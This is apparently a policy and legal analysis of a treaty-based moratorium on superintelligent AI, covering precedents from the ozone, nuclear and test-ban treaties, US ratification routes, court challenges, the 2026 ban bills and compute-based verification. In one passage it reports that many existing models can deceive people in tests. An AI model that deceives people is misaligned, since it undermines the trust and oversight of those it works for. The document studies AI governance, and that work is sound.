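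The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave states a strong reason to join. Parties could not import CFCs from non-parties from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993, so staying outside became more expensive with every new member. The 2025 drafts would restrict trade in AI chips in a similar way, and the small number of chip factories would help. In an August 2025 talk, Scher estimated that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the computing.

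A threat to cut off chips works best against states that can't make their own. It could persuade Brazil or the Gulf states to join a treaty, but it would have little effect on the United States, home of the leading chip designer, and its effect on China would shrink each year as Chinese chip makers improve. Trade rules could therefore help to spread a treaty that the United States and China had already accepted, but they probably couldn't bring one about.

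Aid brought poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its parties created a fund to pay the extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and they promised a larger budget if China and India joined. Both did within two years. Negotiators of an AI moratorium would have little basis for agreeing on a similar payment. Nobody can calculate what a country loses by never training a large model the way an accountant can calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

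Companies could also sell replacements for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international controls before the Protocol was signed. Smaller and specialised AI models replace only part of what larger ones might do. Scher himself points out that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, whereas Nvidia's market value was $4 trillion when he spoke. Comparing a year's sales with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but the AI industry clearly has much more to lose.

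In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling steadily. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The cheating took years to find, which was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but a single undetected violation might be enough to defeat a treaty against superintelligence.

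### Geoengineering and the weak verb

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere or feeding iron to ocean algae so that they absorb carbon dioxide. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until it has an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks. They made an exception for small, controlled research studies. Campaigners often call this agreement a moratorium.

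The decision only "invites" governments to consider the guidance, "according to national circumstances and priorities". It does not amend the convention or create a binding duty to stop. The United States has never ratified the convention.

A narrower decision in 2008 had asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation except in small studies in coastal waters. The following year a German and Indian expedition spread iron over about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry objected, and its research ministry suspended the experiment but let it go ahead after commissioning reviews. In 2012 a private company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico. The Mexican government announced a ban, and the company continued from the United States.

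Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a large scale, probably more because geoengineering has had few paying customers than because of the decisions. The decisions have probably made research more cautious and given opponents a text to cite. For AI, where the profits from going ahead are large, an equally soft decision would achieve less.

The decision, like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, makes the end of the halt depend on the state of the science without specifying who judges it. States did draft a binding rule on marine geoengineering in 2013, as an amendment to the treaty on dumping at sea, but more than a decade later too few had accepted it for it to enter into force.

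### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons, which are most of its parties, agree never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and in Article VI every party promises to negotiate towards disarmament. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, recounts how early plans to put atomic energy under an international body failed. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower proposed spreading nuclear materials and expertise around the world for peaceful purposes, in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb.

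Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain this, since American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal.

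Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that civilian nuclear technology and trained staff from the Atoms for Peace period sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India's 1974 test, for example, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They conclude that sharing a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) under a multilateral agreement spreads it without restraining states determined to build weapons.

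States without nuclear weapons also can't easily enforce the promise of disarmament. In 1996 the ICJ advised unanimously that Article VI requires states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament, the Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found no legal dispute it could hear. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

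An AI version of the bargain would be easier in one way. A reactor stays in the country that receives it, but a supplier can keep an AI model on its own computers, offer access over the internet and cut off a customer who misuses it. Poorer countries may reasonably dislike that dependence. The AI version would be harder in another way, because the treaty's inspectors have a physical threshold to check: fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5% of the fissile isotope of uranium, while bombs use about 90%. Scher concedes that more capable AI is both more useful and more dangerous, so no comparable threshold separates a peaceful model from a threatening one.

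A moratorium would at least require the leading AI powers to stop training large models at the same time as everyone else, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep building weapons while they negotiated disarmament.

### How far does the arms control analogy go?

The narrow chip supply and the heavy power use of large clusters make AI training look controllable. Scher also thinks superintelligence should favour restraint more than nuclear weapons do, because a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. If governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stop, as states did with ozone depletion, which harmed their own citizens. Scher admits that not everyone sees AI as dangerous yet, and the argument has little force with a government that expects to stay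 in control of its AI.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs no large physical infrastructure, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Private companies made CFCs and hunted whales, and treaties dealt with both by obliging states to regulate those companies. The role of private companies in AI therefore counts against a comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments own, but not against a comparison with these treaties. Chesterman raises a more serious objection, arguing that technology companies have become so powerful that states may be unable or unwilling to constrain them, and that the United Nations is badly suited to giving companies a direct role. He points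 out that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index counted in 2022. It is therefore doubtful whether the American government would restrain some of its most valuable companies, and the ozone precedent offers only limited reassurance because CFCs mattered much less to the economy.

The claim about infrastructure is wrong for the largest training runs, though it could become true if algorithms keep improving. The speed of AI progress is a better objection. The parties to the ozone treaty tightened their controls every few years, while the compute needed for a given ability may be falling by a factor of three each year. A similar adjustment procedure for AI would help only if the parties used it much more often.

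Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise the most serious objection in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. States accepted inspectors in nuclear plants partly because inspectors learn little there about a country's other weapons. They argue that inspectors checking how an AI model is used might need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which would expose military and commercial secrets.

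A compute threshold avoids half of this problem. If a treaty bans every training run above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know whether a run is civilian or military. They still need to find out how large it is without learning too much else, and whether they can is a question of verification. The dead zone is therefore a stronger argument against treaties that restrict military uses of AI than against a general cap on training.

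Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or technical watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from markets. Like the ozone trade rules, the cartel would reward members and penalise outsiders. But it would not limit training, so it would not address fears of superintelligence.

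Military advantage is another obstacle, although people may overestimate it. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, doubts that even very advanced AI would make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test its plan and the defender could use decoys and deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, a country that stops training large models gives up less security than its generals fear. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a leader who expects a rival to gain a weapon that could disarm their country may strike early, even if that expectation is wrong.

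Advocates of a halt rarely address Sarah Kreps's argument about the long, uncertain period before human-level AI. She thinks this period is the most dangerous because states may misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. A moratorium would lengthen the period, and without inspections her worry would be well founded. Inspections should reduce the uncertainty by making each side's position clearer.

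Nuclear negotiators also had evidence of harm that AI negotiators lack. Chesterman points out that people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki when Eisenhower spoke in 1953. In May 2025, Chesterman wrote that AI had produced no comparable evidence of harm and that governments had no appetite for an AI version of the IAEA. The claim about governments is slightly less true now, since the 22 signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 wanted to explore a new institution. The claim about harm still holds, because the Hugging Face break-in alarmed many people but did nothing comparable to destroying a city.

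### The fear that a rival would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg claim that China would sign an AI treaty and break it, and they cite earlier treaties as evidence. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and they say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record under arms control treaties. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while countries that cheated kept learning. They regard the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, as a way for Beijing to write the rules and slow down the leader in AI.

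Two Soviet cases support their view more strongly than the examples they give. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to develop such weapons. It also failed to report almost 180,000 whales its fleets killed between the late 1940s and the 1970s, when the whaling commission relied largely on governments' own reports. Both treaties had little independent inspection.

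The Treaty of Versailles is a poor example of undetected cheating, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. Better monitoring would not have fixed that failure of enforcement, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way. The ozone treaty survived cheating within China when outsiders could detect it and the government had reasons to stop it, although far less was at stake than with AI.

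Their own policy also depends on controlling AI inputs. They write that chips, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing. They admit that current controls are being evaded. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they could presumably use the same information to support a treaty. Under a treaty, China would also have agreed to let inspectors in.

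That reply is limited because export controls can succeed by slowing a rival down, even if some chips get through, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to catch every cluster large enough to matter. Export controls also have a different aim. They are meant to keep the United States ahead and do nothing about a dangerous model built in California.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect it to reach ten only with much stricter controls. If that is roughly right, the decline would weaken a treaty as well as their alternative, because the trade rules that would make it expensive to stay outside the treaty rely on the same few factories.

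## How would states consent to a moratorium and put it into national law?

A moratorium that relies on Western control of AI chips would have to start soon, but treaties are often slow to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, largely because of one clause that specifies which states must ratify it.

A treaty could in theory bind AI companies directly instead of relying on national laws. Baker notes that this is less common and expects states would still do most of the enforcing. Scholars have otherwise written little about how any particular country would adopt a moratorium under its constitution, so the analysis has to rely on general constitutional and treaty law.

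### Three American routes

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree, which is 67 if all 100 are present. Democrats will hold 56 seats after the November midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement would give up the American lead in AI, could leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, all of which opponents could cite against it.

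The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, although in practice most bills need 60 senators to end debate. The United States joined the World Trade Organization this way. There is also a precedent in arms control, since Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles by joint resolution. The Senate has since declared several times that it expects agreements that significantly limit American forces to be submitted as treaties, and senators would probably expect the same of a moratorium that covered military AI.

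A president can also conclude an agreement alone. Such an agreement can bind the United States internationally, but it gives the president no new power over private business. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Existing statutes give the president only a little power over training runs. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president acting alone could probably stop large training runs in the government's own laboratories, but not at private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

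| Route | Who approves | Could it ban private training? | What could a later president undo alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | Only with a statute as well | Probably the treaty, but not the statute |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in each house | Yes, if the act that approves it contains the ban | Probably the agreement, but not the act |
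| Agreement by the president alone | President | No, beyond powers Congress has already given | The agreement and any orders under it |

"Probably" appears in the table because the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president may leave a treaty without Congress. In 1979 it dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, as it did for NATO in 2023.

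A treaty is therefore not much more durable than an agreement approved by Congress. The statute lasts longer, provided Congress writes it so that the ban survives the end of the agreement. Even then, a president hostile to the ban could decline to enforce it, as Trump did for months in 2025 with the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app.

### Why a treaty would need a statute

Some treaties become law in American courts as soon as they bind the United States. A moratorium almost certainly would not, because of *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The ICJ had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to consular help, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. President Bush told the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held six to three that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's memorandum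 bound the Texas courts. Under the UN Charter, a member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, and the Supreme Court read this as a promise of future action by the government. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of international law.

The draft treaties use similar language. Under Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states agree to impose regulations on AI developers, which is a promise to legislate. Criminal penalties would require a statute anyway, since only Congress can create federal crimes.

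Congress may be slow to pass the statute that implements a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing act until October 1998. A developer could finish several large training runs in eighteen months. The president can avoid a breach by delaying ratification until the statute is ready, which is the usual precaution, but training would remain legal in the meantime.

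The same chemical weapons act led to *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. All nine justices sided with Bond, and the majority held that Congress had not clearly extended the act to local crimes like hers.

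*Bond* would be little help to a large AI company, because training a frontier model is national commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. But the 2025 drafts also restrict research, and a statute that copied those restrictions could apply to a student who thinks of a better algorithm. A judge who found it absurd to prosecute the student could use *Bond* to read the statute narrowly.

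A falling compute threshold creates a problem that neither case covers. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not enforce as law a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol limiting how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, the United States could go on using. The court said that enforcing the decision would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. So if a treaty's governing council cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the cut could bind the United States under international law without binding American companies. Congress could fix this by passing a statute that directs an American regulator to adopt each new limit within set bounds.

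### Would the ban survive in court?

A treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids, so developers could challenge the statute as they would any other, most likely on property or free speech grounds.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) is the leading case on temporary moratoria. Planners had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. The Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the landowners' argument that a total ban on use, however short, was automatically a taking. Judges must instead weigh the owner's economic loss and reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action.

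Developers would struggle under that test, because they could still use their chips to run existing models. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and the halt reduces their value by a quarter. It loses

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.25 = $750 million

This is a lot of money, but courts have upheld regulations that caused much larger proportional losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court allowed Los Angeles to close a brickyard whose owner said his land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of 92.5%.

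The length of a moratorium could hurt the government's case. The Court in *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism, and a halt that lasts until scientists agree on safety has no end date. A fixed term that Congress must renew would be easier to defend. Confiscating chips would be harder to defend than limiting their use. In 2015 the Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and an order to surrender chips would look similar. A company that won would normally get compensation rather than permission to train, so these claims mostly affect who pays for the moratorium.

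A free speech challenge would be weak against some rules, though stronger against others. American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, including a federal appeals court that ruled on encryption software in 2000. But a compute threshold applies to every large training run, regardless of what the model might output. When a law restricts expression only incidentally, the government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used a test of this kind in January 2025 when it unanimously upheld the TikTok law, deferring to Congress on national security.

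A developer's best reply might be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink. The developer could argue that rationing the computation needed to make a model that writes is likewise unconstitutional. The analogy probably fails, because Minnesota had no good reason to treat the press differently from other businesses, whereas Congress would be limiting computation because it thought the resulting models were dangerous.

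Rules against publishing AI research are much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than limits on training, since they forbid communication because of its subject. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. A ban on discussing better training methods would cover far more people and ideas than that order did. Congress could reasonably enact the training limit separately, so that a court could strike down the research rules and leave the limit in force.

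### China, the European Union and Britain

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It very rarely obstructs the Communist Party leadership's decisions, so approval could be quick. The Chinese constitution does not specify what force treaties have in domestic courts, and the government would presumably issue regulations to its developers. The lack of independent checks is a drawback for the other parties, because no legislature or court would stop the leadership if it later changed its mind.

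The European Union is slower. The Commission negotiates an agreement, and the Council, which represents the member governments, concludes it, usually with the Parliament's consent. The EU already regulates large AI models under its AI Act, so it could probably accept a limit on commercial training by itself. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so a moratorium that covered military AI would probably need ratification by the EU and all 27 members. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada needed the same ratifications, and eight years later several national parliaments still had not approved it.

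The British government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. It must lay the text before both houses for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by repeatedly objecting. But a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an act, so a ban on private training would have to go through the full legislative process.

### The treaty that needs 44 ratifications

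The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It does not enter into force until 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Negotiators wanted the treaty to bind every country that might build a bomb, including India, Pakistan and Israel.

India refused to sign, objecting that the list pressured it to join against its will. President Clinton signed for the United States on the first day, but the Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. China signed in 1996 but has not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing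 the American failure to ratify. That left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing.

The treaty has still done some good. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna has built more than 300 monitoring facilities, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country has announced one since 1998. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

A similar delay in entering into force would harm a moratorium on AI training more than it harmed the test-ban treaty. That treaty's main signatories had already stopped testing and had large arsenals, so most of them could wait. AI developers would keep training in the meantime, perhaps faster, to finish their largest models before the limit began.

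### Named states or an early start?

Suppose a treaty names *n* states, and each has a probability *p* of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others. The treaty then enters into force within ten years with probability *pⁿ*. Even at an optimistic *p* of 95%,

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%, while 0.95² ≈ 90%

Governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and the United States and China are each far less than 95% likely to accept a halt today. But the arithmetic shows that a treaty requiring every state on a long list to join can fail even if nearly all of them would probably do so.

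Starting with few states has the opposite weakness, because a treaty can take effect without the states whose conduct it is meant to restrict. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications from any states and entered into force in January 2021, but none of its parties has nuclear weapons. Miotti's draft requires only two ratifications, so it could take effect without the states where large models are trained.

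A treaty that takes effect without important states can still put pressure on them to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular state to ratify it. Once enough states had done so, it was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. As a non-party, the United States would have had no seat on the executive council and faced limits on chemical trade. The Senate approved the convention five days before the deadline. An AI treaty could create similar pressure if its parties controlled something the United States wanted, but at present American companies design most of the chips that other countries need.

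Negotiators could try a formula instead of naming the states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for 36.1%, refused to ratify. Russia, with 17.4%, could then block the treaty by itself, because the other developed countries accounted for only 46.5%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for it to join the World Trade Organization.

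For AI, the obvious measure would be each country's share of computing power. If the United States had 70%, China 15% and all other countries together 15% (invented figures), a 55% requirement would let the treaty enter into force without China. The requirement would have to exceed 85% to make China's ratification necessary, and at 90% any other country with more than 10% could also block the treaty. It would be simpler for the treaty to name the United States and China as countries that must ratify.

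Naming the two countries as states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect gives each a veto, but each already has one in practice because a halt that left out either would probably fail. Each additional state named gains a new veto, so the list should include only states without which the treaty would be pointless.

Some advocates would start at about this size. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti now proposes bilateral agreements and a coalition of strong countries, without a global regulator. Baker sees good reason to prefer a "minimally viable" agreement concluded as quickly as possible, though he worries about its legitimacy. Negotiators could combine the approaches by having the institutions and reporting duties take effect after perhaps twenty ratifications, and the limit on training only once the United States and China had both joined.

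Another option is to let a treaty take effect first among willing states. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone set very demanding conditions for entry into force but allowed any state to waive them for itself. Most did, and the treaty took effect among them in 1969, decades before the last countries joined.

### Before entry into force

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. Provisional application is binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators held that Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

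Provisional application is fragile because a government can normally end it by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty. Under domestic law, a US president who agreed to apply a moratorium provisionally could open government data centres to visitors or share information about planned training runs, but would need a statute to stop private runs. China's leaders could go further on their own authority. Negotiators would therefore have to make the interim burdens roughly equal, or China would be halting training at its laboratories while American laboratories continued.

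Article 18 obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not become a party. After the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured other governments that the United States would continue to respect this duty. Some Republican senators replied that their vote had ended it.

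It is unclear how much Article 18 would require of a country that had signed a moratorium. A single training run slightly above the limit would probably not defeat the treaty's purpose, since the country could stop afterwards and comply in full. Building a superintelligence would defeat it completely. For acts between these two, the best test is whether the act can be reversed. A government would be hard to excuse if it let a developer publish the weights of a very dangerous model, or built a secret cluster to use after the treaty entered into force. Signatories that wanted more certainty could agree at signing not to permit any training run larger than the largest so far.

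### The ban bills of 2026

A country can also legislate before any treaty exists. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seeking an international ban.

On 29 January, Lord Hunt asked the government in the British Parliament what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard 2026). On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. According to its long title, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence and provide for "monitoring and control powers".

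According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition sensibly avoids comparison with human intelligence, but it may be too broad. A good enough hacking tool could disable a police network without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. The bill also covers "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to superintelligence, and a limit on training compute would fit most naturally there.

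More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government refused but, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, remained open to narrower measures on national security.

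Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is unlikely to go much further. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

The American proposal is much harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the main terms of the House bill:

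- The pause covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust the figure every year.
- Until the new department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that is not yet released.
- People who recklessly break certain provisions face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

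The bill's threshold is ten times higher than the one in the 2025 treaty drafts. If the United States ratified one of those drafts after passing this bill, it would have to lower the figure at once. Counting integer operations is a good idea, since developers could otherwise switch number formats to stay under the limit. The ban on fine-tuning looks less careful because, read literally, it would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

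Under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would, after the pause, submit plans before starting work and need final approval before public deployment. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Many existing models can already deceive people in tests, so this provision could cover more systems than the ban on superintelligence.

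Sanders and Casar changed their bill's central definition within weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could have applied that to products already on sale. The press release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance in "most domains". A defendant would still argue that nobody can tell in advance where that line falls, and American courts strike down criminal laws too vague to give fair warning. The pause is safer on this point because it includes a number.

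Casar has acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Congress could partly answer this objection by making the pause start, or continue, only if China adopted an equivalent law. The bill instead requires the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements that ban superintelligence. The bill's sponsors would also use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

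That instruction would be hard to enforce, because the president controls negotiations. Congress can pass a domestic ban over his veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even with the Democrats' new majorities, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if Democrats hold 259 House seats as Lau and colleagues report, at least 31 Republican representatives. Those 67 senators could not ratify a treaty the president refused to sign. While Trump remains opposed, Congress could therefore halt American training but not secure a matching promise from China.

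The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee, and both expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sanders had earlier tried to slow the industry with a March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

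Other members of Congress prefer to test models and block the dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three such proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a law would suit a conditional treaty, under which officials halt a project when they find an unacceptable risk. It would not implement a flat ban on large training runs, because a developer could still train a model of any size without releasing it.

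## Could compliance be verified, and what access would the law have to grant?

A government that stops its own companies from training large models will want to know whether other governments have done the same. Inspectors could probably check the largest known data centres with existing methods. Hidden clusters are much harder to check, and so is research, which may need only a few computers. Any inspection would need a legal basis, because international inspectors normally may not enter a country without its consent, and most of the relevant buildings belong to private companies.

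### From a declaration to a finding

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has the fullest procedure:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party moves every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. It registers the types, locations and available serial numbers of the chips, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
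2. Inspectors monitor the declared facilities continuously. Besides visiting, they may use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. If they cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.
3. If credible evidence points to a hidden facility, the Executive Council may order a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection on suspicion. The host state must open the site within 24 hours, but need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
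4. A party that suspects another of a breach can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can decide whether there was a breach.

The register makes cheating easier to prove. Once a state has declared its clusters, any undeclared cluster is a breach, so nobody has to prove what its chips computed. The draft also counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice before a planned transfer of AI chips.

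It is hard to know whether the register is complete. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is therefore far below the size that outsiders can reliably detect, so the other parties would depend heavily on the host government's police and sales records for small clusters.

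### How long would a forbidden run take?

The time available to catch a violation depends on the size of the cluster:

time = training compute ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation, meaning that it achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Sixteen chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

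or about five years. A thousand chips would need 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, about 29 days.

These assumptions fit an H100 that calculates with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. Newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers. The draft measures a cluster's capacity by multiplying operations by bits, so a cluster at the limit could perform 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones and would reach 10²⁴ in one year.

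| Cluster | Number format and utilisation | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16-bit, 40% | 5 years |
| 16 H100s | 8-bit, 50% | 2 years |
| Chips equivalent to 16 H100s | 4-bit, 50% | 1 year |
| 1,000 H100s | 16-bit, 40% | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 8-bit, 50% | 12 days |
| 1,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip | 8-bit, 50% | 5 days |

A register that states update every 90 days is clearly too slow by itself, since a thousand H100s could finish three forbidden runs between updates even at the slowest speed in the table. Occasional visits don't help much either. If inspectors arrive unannounced at random times, on average once every 90 days, their chance of arriving during a 29-day run is

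1 − e^(−29/90) ≈ 28%

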